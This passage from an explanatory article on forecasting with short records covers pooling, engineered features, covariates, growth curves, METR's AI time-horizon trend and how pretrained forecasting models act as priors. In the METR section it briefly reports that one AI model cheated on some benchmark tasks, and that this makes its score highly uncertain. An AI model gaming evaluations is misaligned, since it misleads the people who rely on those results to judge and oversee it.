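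They tested the model on weekly sales of 86 Intel processors, with records of up to 187 weeks. The attributes were generation, number of cores, clock speed and average price. The table gives each method's mean absolute error as a percentage of the error from the Bass model, a standard growth curve for new products.

| Method | 1 to 8 weeks ahead | 9 to 16 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bass model | 100 | 100 |
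| Bayesian nonparametric model | 87 | 96 |
| Quantile regression forest | 68 | 77 |
| Combination of smoothed life-cycle curves | 56 | 67 |
| Diffusion model | 47 | 57 |

The diffusion model's error was about 15% lower than the best alternative's at both horizons. These figures average over forecasts made at successive dates, so they don't show the accuracy of forecasts made before launch.

The other test used Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhou and colleagues took 12 language-model repositories and forecast the number of new "likes" per day during 24 periods in which they appeared on the site's trending list. The model used five days of data to forecast the next five. Its mean absolute error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.38, compared with 0.45 for the best alternative. The error rose to 0.43 without the curves of similar repositories and to 0.40 without the attributes,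 so most of the advantage came from the similar repositories. The test is small, and it included only repositories that had become popular enough to trend, whereas a company launching a product also has to allow for failure.

### When pooling hurts

Partial pooling reduces the average error over all products, but it can increase the error for an unusual one. Suppose a product's true sales are 20 units above the group average, when products typically differ from that average by 5. After two months, partial pooling moves the product's estimate two-thirds of the way to the group average, and the expected squared error is 183, compared with 50 for the product's own average. After 36 months, the expected squared error is 6.3 with partial pooling and 2.8 for the product's own average.

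An outlier can also make pooling less useful for the other products. If one of ten products sells 50 units more than the rest, the estimate of t² rises from 25 to about 270. The forecast for a product with two months of sales then puts 84% of its weight on that product's own noisy average instead of 33%, so it benefits little from the other products' data. A heavy-tailed prior reduces both problems, as it did with the doubtful survey.

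Grouping the wrong series together also increases forecast error. Clark and Huber tried a version of their method that pulled all coefficients towards a single average for the whole collection. For the series with 500 months of data, its error was 60% higher than that of separate regressions at short horizons and 24% higher at long ones. With clusters, the increase was only 5% to 7%. Clusters are harder to identify when every record is short, because it is hard to tell from a few months of sales which group a product belongs to.

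Shocks that hit all series at once also limit pooling. If the noise in any two products has a correlation of r, the average of K products is only as precise as the average of K/(1 + (K − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.5, averaging 40 products is about as precise as averaging two independent ones. The overfitting limit that favours global models also assumes independent series, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman note that the guarantee weakens when series depend heavily on one another.

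Clark and Huber saw this effect when they applied their method to 43 US price series, with records of 72 to 588 months. In the largest cluster, the series had largely separate errors, and the interval for the cluster's average response was four to six times narrower than that for a typical series. In most of the smaller clusters, the series shared most of their errors, and the interval was only 10% to 30% narrower. Similarly, if a competitor's closure raised the sales of all 40 of the company's products in the same month, the 40 records would contain only one such event.

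## What do engineered features and known growth laws add?

The company's 36 months of sales include only one closure of a competitor, but the company knows which month it happened. The forecaster can add this knowledge to the model as a feature, an input variable built by hand, that is 0 before the closure and 1 afterwards. This adds one parameter, the size of the jump in sales. The forecaster can then keep the first 24 months of data without letting them distort the forecast, because the model estimates the new level from the last 12 months and the seasonal pattern from all 36.

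### Fewer parameters for the same pattern

A model with monthly dummies estimates each month's effect separately from its neighbours'. For many products, though, May's sales lie between April's and June's, and Fourier terms build in this smoothness. The first sine and cosine pair completes one cycle a year, the second completes two, and so on. Each pair uses two parameters and can produce a wave of any height that peaks at any time of year. Five pairs and one extra cosine can reproduce any monthly pattern, but they use eleven parameters, the same as dummies, so Fourier terms save parameters only if the forecaster leaves out the faster waves.

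How many waves a forecaster can leave out depends on the shape of the pattern. The table compares two patterns, using 36 months of trend-free data with noise of 10 units. In one, sales follow a smooth wave that peaks 15 units above average in December. In the other, sales are flat except in December, when they are 50 units higher. Each figure is the estimation error, about 2.8 per parameter, plus the squared error from the part of the pattern that the features cannot reproduce.

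| Seasonal features | Parameters, with the level | Extra squared error, smooth wave | Extra squared error, December spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 115 | 194 |
| One Fourier pair | 3 | 8 | 165 |
| December indicator | 2 | 98 | 6 |
| One Fourier pair and a December indicator | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| Monthly dummies | 12 | 33 | 33 |

A single Fourier pair has a quarter of the dummies' error on the smooth wave but five times their error on the spike. A forecaster who knows only that sales vary smoothly apart from Christmas can include both the Fourier pair and a Christmas indicator and get a third of the dummies' error in either case.

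Fourier terms reduce estimation error more when the cycle is longer, which is why Hyndsight recommends them when the cycle is long relative to the sample. With two years of weekly data, estimating a separate average for each of the 52 weeks adds 50% to the noise variance, while estimating a level and three Fourier pairs adds 7%.

Some features add no parameters to estimate. February has 28 days in most years, against an average of about 30.4, so a shop with steady daily trade sells 8% less in February than in an average month. Dividing each month's sales by its number of days removes that dip.

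Calendar features can also supply facts that the record lacks. Easter fell in March in 2024 and in April in 2025 and 2026, and will fall in March again in 2027. With a record from 2024 to 2026, the seasonal naive forecast for April 2027 copies April 2026, which contained Easter. An Easter indicator moves the effect to March and adds one parameter, but the company has only three Easters to estimate it from.

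### Assumptions about the trend

Differencing, which the ARIMA section introduced, assumes that changes in sales are more stable than their level. The assumption costs one observation and no coefficient. Damping is a similar assumption about growth. If the current trend is b units a month, a damped forecast h months ahead is

level + b × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

where φ is a number slightly below 1. With φ fixed at 0.9, a year's growth counts as 6.5 months of the current trend, and growth over any period never exceeds 9 months' worth. Because the forecaster sets φ in advance, the data have no extra parameter to support.

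The next table repeats the earlier example of a straight line fitted to 12 months and extended by another 12, with noise of 10 units. The expected squared errors exclude the noise in the new month.

| True growth, units a month | Full line | Damped line, φ = 0.9 | Historical average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 223 | 108 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 223 | 116 | 85 |
| 1 | 223 | 139 | 315 |
| 2 | 223 | 231 | 1,233 |
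| 3 | 223 | 385 | 2,765 |

In this example, damping beats the full line for any growth below 1.9 units a month because it reduces the effect of the badly estimated slope, even though the true trend never flattens. The historical average does better than damping below 0.6 units a month, but quickly gets worse above that. Damping is therefore a sensible default for a forecaster who cannot tell slow growth from fast, and the case for it is stronger when the real trend flattens.

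### Too many candidates

Engineered features save parameters only if the forecaster chooses them from prior knowledge. Searching the data for features adds a risk of overfitting that the parameter count doesn't reflect. If a forecaster tries several candidate features unrelated to sales and keeps the one that fits the history best, that feature may fit only by chance, and the parameter count won't include the candidates that were rejected.

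| Useless candidates tried | Extra squared error, in units of σ²/T | As a share of the noise variance, 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 8% |
| 20 | 4.9 | 14% |
| 100 | 7.7 | 21% |

These figures assume unrelated candidate features and a large sample. After a search through 100 candidates, the final model has only one coefficient but forecasts as badly as a model with almost eight useless ones. The selected feature also looks convincing, because its coefficient is typically about 2.7 standard errors from zero.

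Keeping every candidate feature without regularisation is no safer. The least-squares forecasts of the US economy described earlier were many times worse with seven variables than with three.

### Variables from outside the record

Outside variables, or covariates, help a forecast only as far as the forecaster knows or can predict their future values. Suppose temperature typically moves ice cream sales by 10 units either way, on top of noise of 10 units. Ignoring temperature gives a squared error of 200, and knowing it in advance cuts the error to 100. A weather forecast that captures 80% of the temperature variation gives 120. Six months ahead, nobody can forecast temperature better than the seasonal average, so the error is back at 200. Holidays, prices, promotions and opening days are more useful because the company knows or decides them in advance.

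Several pretrained forecasting models (neural networks trained once on many series and then applied to new ones) now accept covariates. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes one from The Forecasting Company. Its layers alternate between processing data along time and across variables, as do those of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3.0. When a variable's future values are known, the network receives them for the whole horizon along with the past values. In the last phase of training, 40% of the series drawn came from simulations with built-in links between covariates and the series to be forecast. A small part of these simulations also included decoy covariates with no signal.

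To isolate the effect of covariates, Meyer and colleagues ran the smaller of their two models on each task of a public benchmark both with and without them. They measured skill as the percentage by which a model's loss falls below that of the seasonal naive forecast, averaged geometrically over tasks.

| Covariates supplied | Tasks | Skill without | Skill with | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
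| Known over the horizon | 30 | 36.7 | 43.0 | 19 |
| Known only for the past | 12 | 32.9 | 35.6 | 9 |

Covariates with known future values lowered the average loss by 10%, and those with only past values lowered it by 4%. The effect varied widely between tasks. Forecasts of demand and of solar and wind output cut the loss on German electricity prices by 51%. Planned promotions, holidays and opening days cut it by 43% on daily sales at the Rossmann drugstore chain. On Walmart's M5 sales data, eight covariates covering prices, events and food-stamp days changed the loss by less than 2% in weekly and monthly forecasts. Covariates increased the loss on 11 of the 30 tasks with known futures, including a 15% increase when the model received weather data for a 15-minute electricity series. Training with decoys evidently did not teach the model to ignore every useless input.

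Timing matters as much as the choice of variable. When Meyer and colleagues shifted the German demand and generation forecasts by 16 hours relative to the prices, the loss roughly doubled, which wiped out nearly the whole gain. A company that records promotions by the week it planned them rather than the week they ran could lose the benefit in the same way.

Models that cannot use covariates do worse on tasks that include them. TiRex, which forecasts each series from its own history alone, had a skill of 42.6 on the full benchmark of 100 tasks and 38.7 on the 42 tasks with covariates. Its successor TiRex-2, which can use covariates, had 45.5 and 44.8, respectively.

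### Information in words

Much of what a company knows about its future is in text, such as "the shop will be closed for repairs in March". *Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 71 forecasting tasks in which the accompanying text is essential to the forecast. In one task, the text states that a cash machine will be inaccessible for part of the forecast period, so withdrawals will be zero during that time. In another, a short history rises steadily, but the text explains that the series peaks every summer, gives statistics on its past values and rules out a further rise.

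Williams and colleagues compared language models given both the history and the text with methods given only numbers. Their score measures how far the whole forecast distribution is from the outcome, with extra weight on the period the text is about and a penalty for impossible values. Lower scores are better.

| Method | All tasks | Tasks with information about the future | Tasks with causal information |
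|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B, with text | 0.159 | 0.075 | 0.398 |
| GPT-4o, with text | 0.274 | 0.121 | 0.858 |
| Chronos-Large, numbers only | 0.326 | 0.379 | 0.460 |
| ARIMA, numbers only | 0.475 | 0.350 | 0.440 |
| ETS, numbers only | 0.530 | 0.315 | 0.508 |

The text improved the largest Llama model's score by 67.1%, which implies a score of about 0.48 without it, no better than ARIMA's. The model's advantage over ARIMA therefore came from the text, not from skill with numbers. Statements about the future were the easiest to use. Statements about cause and effect helped much less, and GPT-4o did about twice as badly as ARIMA on tasks that included them.

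GPT-4o ranked slightly better on average than the large Llama, but its average score was much worse because its forecasts occasionally missed by more than five times the range of the true values. One such failure involved a text with numbers in scientific notation. The smallest model tested, Qwen-2.5 with half a billion parameters, scored worse with the text than without it. All these models date from 2024, several generations ago, so current ones probably make such errors less often.

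The benchmark also overstates how much text helps in practice. Every text was written by hand to be relevant and true, and in some tasks the numbers were altered to match it. A company's own notes contain irrelevant remarks and plans that change. It is prudent to forecast both with and without the text and look into any large difference.

### Equations for growth

Sometimes a forecaster knows the process itself. The simplest epidemic model divides a population of N people into those who can still catch a disease (S), those who are infectious (I) and those who have recovered, and it has two parameters:

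new infections per day = β × S × I / N

recoveries per day = γ × I

Early on, almost everyone can catch the disease, so infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − γ, the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. As the number of susceptible people, S, shrinks, infections grow more slowly, peak and then fall. A model with these equations can predict a peak from data that show only growth, whereas an extrapolated exponential never turns down.

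Early case counts alone cannot predict the peak, because they reveal only the difference between the transmission rate β and the recovery rate γ. If infections grow at a rate of 0.1 a day and people stay infectious for 5 days on average, then γ is 0.2 and β is 0.3. Each case infects 1.5 others at the start, 6% of the population is infectious at the peak, and 58% eventually catch the disease. If people stay infectious for 10 days, the same early growth means each case infects two others at the start, 15% are infectious at the peak, and 80% eventually catch the disease. Clinical data on how long patients stay infectious can distinguish between these scenarios long before case counts can. The forecast still assumes that people do not change their behaviour as the disease spreads.

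Logistic growth has the same problem in its simplest form. A quantity grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling K. Starting from 10 with a growth rate of 0.2 per step, its value at step t is

K / (1 + (K/10 − 1) × e^(−0.2t))

The table follows two such curves that differ only in their ceilings, next to an exponential with no ceiling.

| Step | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 10,000 | No ceiling |
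|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 69 | 73 | 74 |
| 20 | 355 | 518 | 546 |
| 30 | 803 | 2,877 | 4,034 |
| 40 | 968 | 7,490 | 29,810 |

The two curves with ceilings differ by 6% at step 10 and nearly eightfold at step 40. A ceiling slows growth in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At step 10 that share is 7% for the lower ceiling and 0.7% for the higher one, so neither has had much effect on the data yet.

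Suppose each observation has a random error of about 10%, and the forecaster also has to estimate the starting value and the growth rate. The eleven observations up to step 10 then separate the two ceilings by only 0.15 standard errors, because small changes in the estimated starting value and growth rate hide the rest of the difference. After 21 observations the separation reaches 2 standard errors, but by then the curve with the lower ceiling has passed a third of that ceiling. A ceiling estimated by fitting a logistic curve to early data therefore depends mostly on noise.

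For a new product, the growth curve's ceiling can come from outside knowledge, such as a count of the customers who could ever buy it. An error in that count mostly affects distant forecasts, with little effect on the next few steps. Knowing the general form of the curve doesn't guarantee accuracy either, as the Bass growth curve came last in the earlier test on Intel processors.

### How long a task can AI complete?

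One closely watched series, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, has few points and no known ceiling. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, has an AI agent attempt the tasks, and fits a curve that relates success to human time. The agent's score is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. METR calls this score a "time horizon", which is unrelated to how far ahead a forecast reaches.

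Each new AI model adds at most one point, so the record is short. The latest points come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update shows that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

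Earlier estimates of the doubling time were longer and varied with the period of data used. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. METR's own fits of 20 February 2026, as listed in the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, gave 182.7 days for the whole series and 122.6 days for the data from 2023 onwards. Before METR added new models and revised its method, the second figure was 165.3 days.

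The next table extends the series from November 2026 under six assumptions, with a working week counted as 40 hours. The first three are exponentials with different doubling times. In the fourth, the doubling time starts at 3.6 months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The last two are logistic curves with a current doubling time of 3.6 months and arbitrary ceilings.

| Assumed curve | November 2027 | November 2028 |
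|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 182.7 days | 160 hours | 640 hours |
| Doubling every 122.6 days | 315 hours | 2,480 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 400 hours | 4,100 hours |
| Doublings that speed up by 10% each time | 580 hours | 55,000 hours |
| Logistic, ceiling of 400 hours | 240 hours | 380 hours |
| Logistic, ceiling of 4,000 hours | 380 hours | 2,070 hours |

After one year, the highest forecast is less than four times the lowest. After two years, it is about 145 times the lowest, and the forecasts range from roughly two months to 27 years of full-time work. The speeding-up curve also reaches an infinite task length after three years, so it cannot hold for long.

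METR found that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which accelerates like the fourth curve in the table. It rejects a logistic fit because it has seen no slowdown, and it warns that fitting only the left side of such a curve can give "wildly different asymptotes", the same weakness as in the example with two ceilings. The shorter doubling times since then fit a one-off change to a faster exponential about as well as they fit continuing acceleration, but the two forecasts differ more than tenfold by the end of 2028.

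Extrapolating from a short window would have worked badly this year. *AGI Progress Journal* also estimated a doubling time of 45.5 days for the six months before February, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Growth at that pace would have produced a time horizon of about 770 hours by 20 November, nine months later. METR's fit from 2023 onwards would have given 56 hours and its fit to the whole series 34, while the actual figure was roughly 40. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but it is consistent with the general rule that a slope estimated from a few recent points is mostly noise.

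Forecasts that relied on the longer trend have tended to be too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median task length of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 reached about half her median within weeks. The November figure is near her 80th percentile. A related series measures the length of tasks that models solve without first writing out their reasoning. A forecast from data up to April 2026 put this length at 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra is already at 15 to 40 minutes.

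### How solid are the points?

The most recent points are also the least certain. In the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 of 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR later said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) also reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent results by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if those attempts are excluded and more than 270 if they count as successes. The November update includes longer tasks, which should reduce this uncertainty.

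Errors that affect all models alike barely change the estimated growth rate, because multiplying every point by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the series while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the task lengths could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is about four months' growth, which is small compared with the differences between the curves after two years. The slope could also be wrong if METR used stronger experts to time the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

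Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the new estimates, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time is therefore a convenient description of the past, but it has no underlying growth law, unlike the growth of an epidemic.

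Other AI forecasts also depend on the choice of curve. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated when AI could replace a company's best human researchers. An exponential extrapolation of how much staff say AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. A linear extrapolation of AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and a model in which AI speeds up its own development gave February 2027.

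A well-fitted curve can also forecast the wrong quantity. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's data on its own research work with task lengths at 80% success projected from METR's series and a second capability index. The projected lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that gap equals about 18 months of growth, more than any plausible error in METR's individual measurements. Forecasting what AI will do inside companies requires data from those companies, which covers an even shorter period.

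## How does a pretrained forecasting model handle a short history?

A pretrained forecasting model learns patterns from the many series in its training collection, whereas a forecaster who adds an Easter indicator or a growth ceiling to a model has to know about the pattern beforehand. Users apply the pretrained model to a new series without changing its weights, which forecasters call zero-shot forecasting.

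TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026, is one of the most accurate pretrained forecasting models on public benchmarks. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) reports that the model has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion points from real and simulated series. A company with 24 months of sales has far too little data to estimate that many parameters, but it can still use the model because its sales history serves only as input.

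### One forecast, step by step

Suppose the company gives TimesFM-3 the 24 months of sales it has for a product and asks for the next 12. The software first puts the history on a standard scale, usually by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, add that TimesFM-3 also removes a straight line from strongly trending series. The t0 model of Meyer and colleagues includes a further step that compresses extreme values:

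scaled value = arcsinh((value − mean) / standard deviation)

If sales have a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, a month of 120 becomes 0.88 and a month of 180 becomes 2.09. The second month is four times as far from the mean as the first, but only 2.4 times as far after the transformation, so one unusual month has less influence. The software reverses the scaling after the network produces its forecast, so recording sales in cents instead of euros multiplies the forecast by 100 and changes nothing else.

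TimesFM-3 processes the scaled history in patches of 32 consecutive points. Twenty-four months don't fill a patch, so the software puts eight zeros in front of them and marks the zeros as missing. Without the marking, the zeros would count as months with no sales, which in the 24-month example would lower the mean from 100 to 75 and raise the standard deviation above 43. A 36-month history needs two patches, and the earlier one contains 28 zeros and four months of sales. In t0, missing points affect neither the scaling nor the error that the network learns from.

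A network is more likely to handle a partly filled patch well if its training data included such patches. Meyer and colleagues shifted the edges of their training series at random, so that many began with padding. *FlexCast* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) went further, varying the length of the visible history and the position and length of the stretch to be predicted. When parts of the method were removed one at a time, varying the contexts and hiding one continuous stretch accounted for most of the accuracy.

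Next, the network turns each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers and passes the lists through 20 layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates a patch's list with a weighted average of information from that patch and earlier ones. The network gives each patch a score that depends on its contents, and the weights are

weight of a patch = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all patches

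With 96 months of history, three patches with scores of 0, 1 and 2 would have weights of 9%, 24% and 67%. A different series would produce different scores and weights from the same network parameters. Chen and Wang contrast this with a vector autoregression, which applies the same coefficients to every stretch of history. With 24 months, the network has only one patch to weigh, so it has to extract any December peak from the 24 numbers inside that patch.

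The software adds empty patches after the history, and the network fills them all with the forecast in one pass. Earlier versions of TimesFM forecast one patch at a time and used each result as input for the next, so early errors carried over into later months. Shen and colleagues found that generating a forecast from left to right did not consistently improve accuracy.

For each of the 12 months, TimesFM-3 returns nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Sales should stay below the 90th percentile nine times out of ten, and the 50th percentile serves as the point forecast. Developers train networks to produce quantiles by minimizing the pinball loss. For the 90th percentile, this loss is 0.9 for every unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for every unit by which it falls short. If the forecast is 120, the loss is 9 for sales of 130 and 1 for sales of 110. The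 average loss is lowest when outcomes exceed the forecast one time in ten.

Nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, give at most an 80% interval, but a company deciding how much stock to hold may want the 95th or 99th percentile. The t0 software originally returned the 90th percentile when asked for a higher one, so its 99th percentile forecasts exceeded only 89.3% of outcomes. Extending the tails with an exponential curve through the two outermost quantiles raised that to 98.4% without retraining.

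The best patch size depends on the type of network. In *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models*, Yehya, Pantea and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical networks with different patch sizes and tested them on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks. Networks in which every patch can use information from every other patch did best with patches of 8 points, which gave the lowest MASE on 57 tasks. Networks like TimesFM-3, in which a patch uses information only from earlier ones, did best overall with patches of 64. Twenty-four months would fill three patches of 8, but Yehya and colleagues built their networks for contexts of 1,024 to 4,096 points, so it is unclear from their results whether small patches help with short monthly records.

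### The training collection as a prior

Apart from the scaling, this procedure estimates no parameters from the company's sales. It therefore avoids the added error of about σ²/T per coefficient that makes flexible models fail on short records. But it carries a different risk, that the training series were unlike the company's.

The earlier survey, which estimated sales of 100 units a month and was worth eight months of data, shows what a network learns from its training series. Suppose a forecaster simulates a million such products. For each one, the computer draws an average from the survey's distribution and then generates nine months of sales. The forecaster then fits a regression that predicts the ninth month from the first eight. With so many products, the regression will arrive almost exactly at

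forecast = 50 + (sum of the eight months) / 16

If sales average 110, the forecast is 105, the same as Bayes' rule gave. The forecaster never used Bayes' rule, and the prior came from the choice of which products to simulate.

For any training collection, the best forecast under squared error after a given history is the average continuation of all the series that could have begun that way, weighted by how often they do. In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) state this as a problem in decision theory, where the goal of training is to find the forecasting rule with the lowest average loss over a distribution of data-generating processes. If that distribution is a Bayesian model's prior, the best rule is the Bayesian forecast. They describe large pretrained models as approximating this forecast, with the training collection as the prior. The approximation depends on the size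 of the network and how long it was trained.

A pretrained model's prior depends partly on its developers' choices. Meyer and colleagues trained t0 on about three million real series and some 21 million artificial ones. In the last phase, 8% of the series drawn for training were real and 26% were mixtures of real series. The rest came from random mathematical formulas and simulated networks of causes. The training data of TimesFM-3 include Wikipedia page views and Google search trends. Nobody can express either model's prior as a number of observations, as one can with information from a survey.

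Scaling also limits what the prior can contain. After one month of sales, the scaled history is 0, whether the company sold 5 units or 5,000. After two months with different sales, plain scaling by the mean and standard deviation gives either −1 followed by 1 or 1 followed by −1, which shows only whether sales rose or fell. The prior can therefore describe how often growth continues or how strong seasonal patterns tend to be, but not a typical level of sales. For a newly launched product, a survey or the records of earlier products contain information that a pretrained model cannot recover from the history.

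TimesFM-3 receives no dates or seasonal period unless the user adds them as extra variables. Without them, 24 monthly values and 24 identical hourly values would get the same forecast, although a monthly series usually repeats after 12 steps and an hourly one after 24. On the Bayesian reading, the forecast combines the possible cycles, weighting each by how well it fits the history. Classical software can avoid this uncertainty because the user tells it that the data are monthly.

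### Networks trained only on simulated series

The Bayesian interpretation is imprecise for a model trained on web traffic and search trends, because nobody can write down the distribution those series came from. It becomes precise when every training series comes from a known simulation. Prior-data fitted networks, introduced in 2022, are trained this way. The developer specifies a prior, repeatedly draws a small artificial dataset from it, and trains a network to predict points held back from each dataset. The trained network approximates the Bayesian forecast for that prior in a single pass, without the lengthy sampling that Bayesian software normally needs.

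One such network, TabPFN, was trained on artificial tables rather than time series. Its developers adapted it to forecasting by turning dates into table columns. In the GIFT-Eval results that Meyer and colleagues list, the adapted version's loss was 46% below the seasonal naive forecast's, compared with 54% for TimesFM-3. Training on artificial tables alone thus achieved most of TimesFM-3's improvement, although the two networks also differ in size and design.

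Montero-Manso and Scharth applied the idea to the classical models themselves. For Holt-Winters smoothing of quarterly data, their recipe has three steps, repeated over a very large number of simulated series:

1. Draw the three smoothing parameters at random between 0 and 1, and starting values for the level, trend and seasons between −10 and 10.
2. Simulate a series of 11 to 64 observations with these values and random noise.
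3. Have the network estimate the parameters, or forecast the next values, and adjust its weights to reduce the error.

They then compared the network with maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, which chooses the parameters that make the observed series most probable. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated parameters. The last column, added for comparison, gives the error from ignoring the data and always estimating 0.5.

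| Smoothing parameter | Maximum likelihood | Network trained for accuracy | Network trained for low bias | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Trend | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| Seasonal | 0.134 | 0.026 | 0.062 | 0.083 |

For the level parameter, the network's squared error was a third of that of maximum likelihood. For the trend and seasonal parameters, maximum likelihood did worse than a constant guess of 0.5, so it was mostly fitting noise on series this short. The network trained for low bias had almost none, but its variance was high enough that its error on the trend parameter was three times that of the constant guess.

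The test favoured the network, because the test series came from the same distribution as its training series, while maximum likelihood used no information about which parameter values were likely. In a simpler experiment with series of 16 observations and only a level to track, a conventional Bayesian estimate with the same prior performed about as well as the network. Most of the gain therefore comes from the prior, and the network is a fast way of computing with it. Maximum likelihood was the better method when the level hardly changed over time.

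### Why the advantage fades with length

Montero-Manso and Scharth also compared forecasts for series of 16, 32 and 64 observations. At each length, they counted how often the network's forecast beat maximum likelihood on 20,000 test series as they increased the number of simulated series used in training. The network could beat maximum likelihood at all three lengths, but longer series required more simulated training series. Holt-Winters, which has three parameters, also required more than simple exponential smoothing, which has one. They reported these results only as smoothed curves, so the order of the training requirements is reliable but the exact amounts are not.

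The earlier rule for estimation error explains the pattern. If each parameter adds about 1/T of the noise variance to the forecast error, three smoothing parameters add about 19% at 16 observations, 9% at 32 and 5% at 64. A better way of estimating them could remove roughly that much error at most. A network's imperfections don't shrink as the user's history grows, so the network must be closer to ideal to stay ahead on longer histories. In the simulations, the two methods' squared errors were practically equal well before 64 observations.

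The network also did well on real data. Montero-Manso and Scharth trained a version on simulated yearly, quarterly and monthly series and applied it to the 1,001 series of the M1 competition. Its average percentage error was 17.3%, compared with 18.6% for the same family of ETS models fitted by maximum likelihood. Fitting the ETS models to minimise the average error one to three steps ahead gave 17.6%, which is about three-quarters of the network's improvement over maximum likelihood.

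On the competition's preferred measure, the median percentage error, the small network also beat Chronos-2, a general pretrained model with about 120 million parameters, at every reported horizon. Its error was 4.3% against 5.2% one step ahead and 11.9% against 12.2% eighteen steps ahead. A narrow prior that suits the data can thus beat a broad one. In another test, widening the prior helped a little. The simulated series were weighted averages of an ARIMA and an ETS series, and the resulting network had a MASE of 3.01 on the yearly series of M4, compared with 3.09 for the ETS network and 3.08 for an ARIMA network. A plain average of the ETS and ARIMA networks' forecasts was almost as good, and the new network beat it on only 51% of the series.

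Training a network on simulated series can also replace the choice between models. Montero-Manso and Scharth trained a network to decide whether a series contains a trend and compared it with AICc on 128,000 simulated series. AICc wrongly found a trend in about 23% of the series without one, compared with about 2% for the network. The network missed about 7% of the real trends, and AICc missed about 4%. They also describe a related experiment in which a network trained on simulated seasonal ARIMA series forecast real data better than automatic ARIMA software. They explain that the software picks one model and treats its parameters as exact, whereas the network approximates an average over all the models and parameters that could have produced the history.

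### Intervals that are right on average

Averaging over parameters also widens prediction intervals to account for uncertainty about the parameters. In Montero-Manso and Scharth's simulations of autoregressions with five coefficients and 12 to 64 observations, the classical intervals were too narrow because they ignored this uncertainty. The network's intervals had the right coverage on average over all simulated series, but their coverage varied with the true coefficients.

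A Bayesian interval has the same limitation, because its coverage is correct only on average over the prior. Coverage can be well below the target for some types of series if it is above the target for others. To correct this, Montero-Manso and Scharth generated many series from each set of coefficients, measured the coverage for each set, and penalised the network for any deviation from the target. This removed most of the variation in coverage with almost no loss of accuracy. The method needs repeated histories from the same process, but a company has only one history for each product.

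General pretrained models have been close to their stated coverage on average. The 80% intervals of t0 contained 78.4% of outcomes over all of GIFT-Eval, and those of Chronos-2 contained 74.4% on a subset of 12 datasets. These averages don't guarantee similar coverage for a particular short series. Coverage of each month also differs from coverage of the whole forecast. In the autoregression experiment, intervals meant to contain each future value 95% of the time contained every value in the forecast period only about 75.5% of the time.

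### A prior built from economic models

General pretrained models may suit some fields badly because their training collections contain few series from those fields. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, note that this is true of economics and propose a model whose prior comes from economic forecasting methods. Their one-million-parameter network reads the history one month at a time and updates a running summary, much as exponential smoothing updates its level.

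They avoid patches because they think patches blur the timing of month-to-month movements that matter for economic forecasts. A list of 1,280 numbers can hold all 32 values of a patch, so this loss isn't inevitable, but a network must learn to preserve the values. They chose the design mainly for speed, which lets them update the model whenever new data appear.

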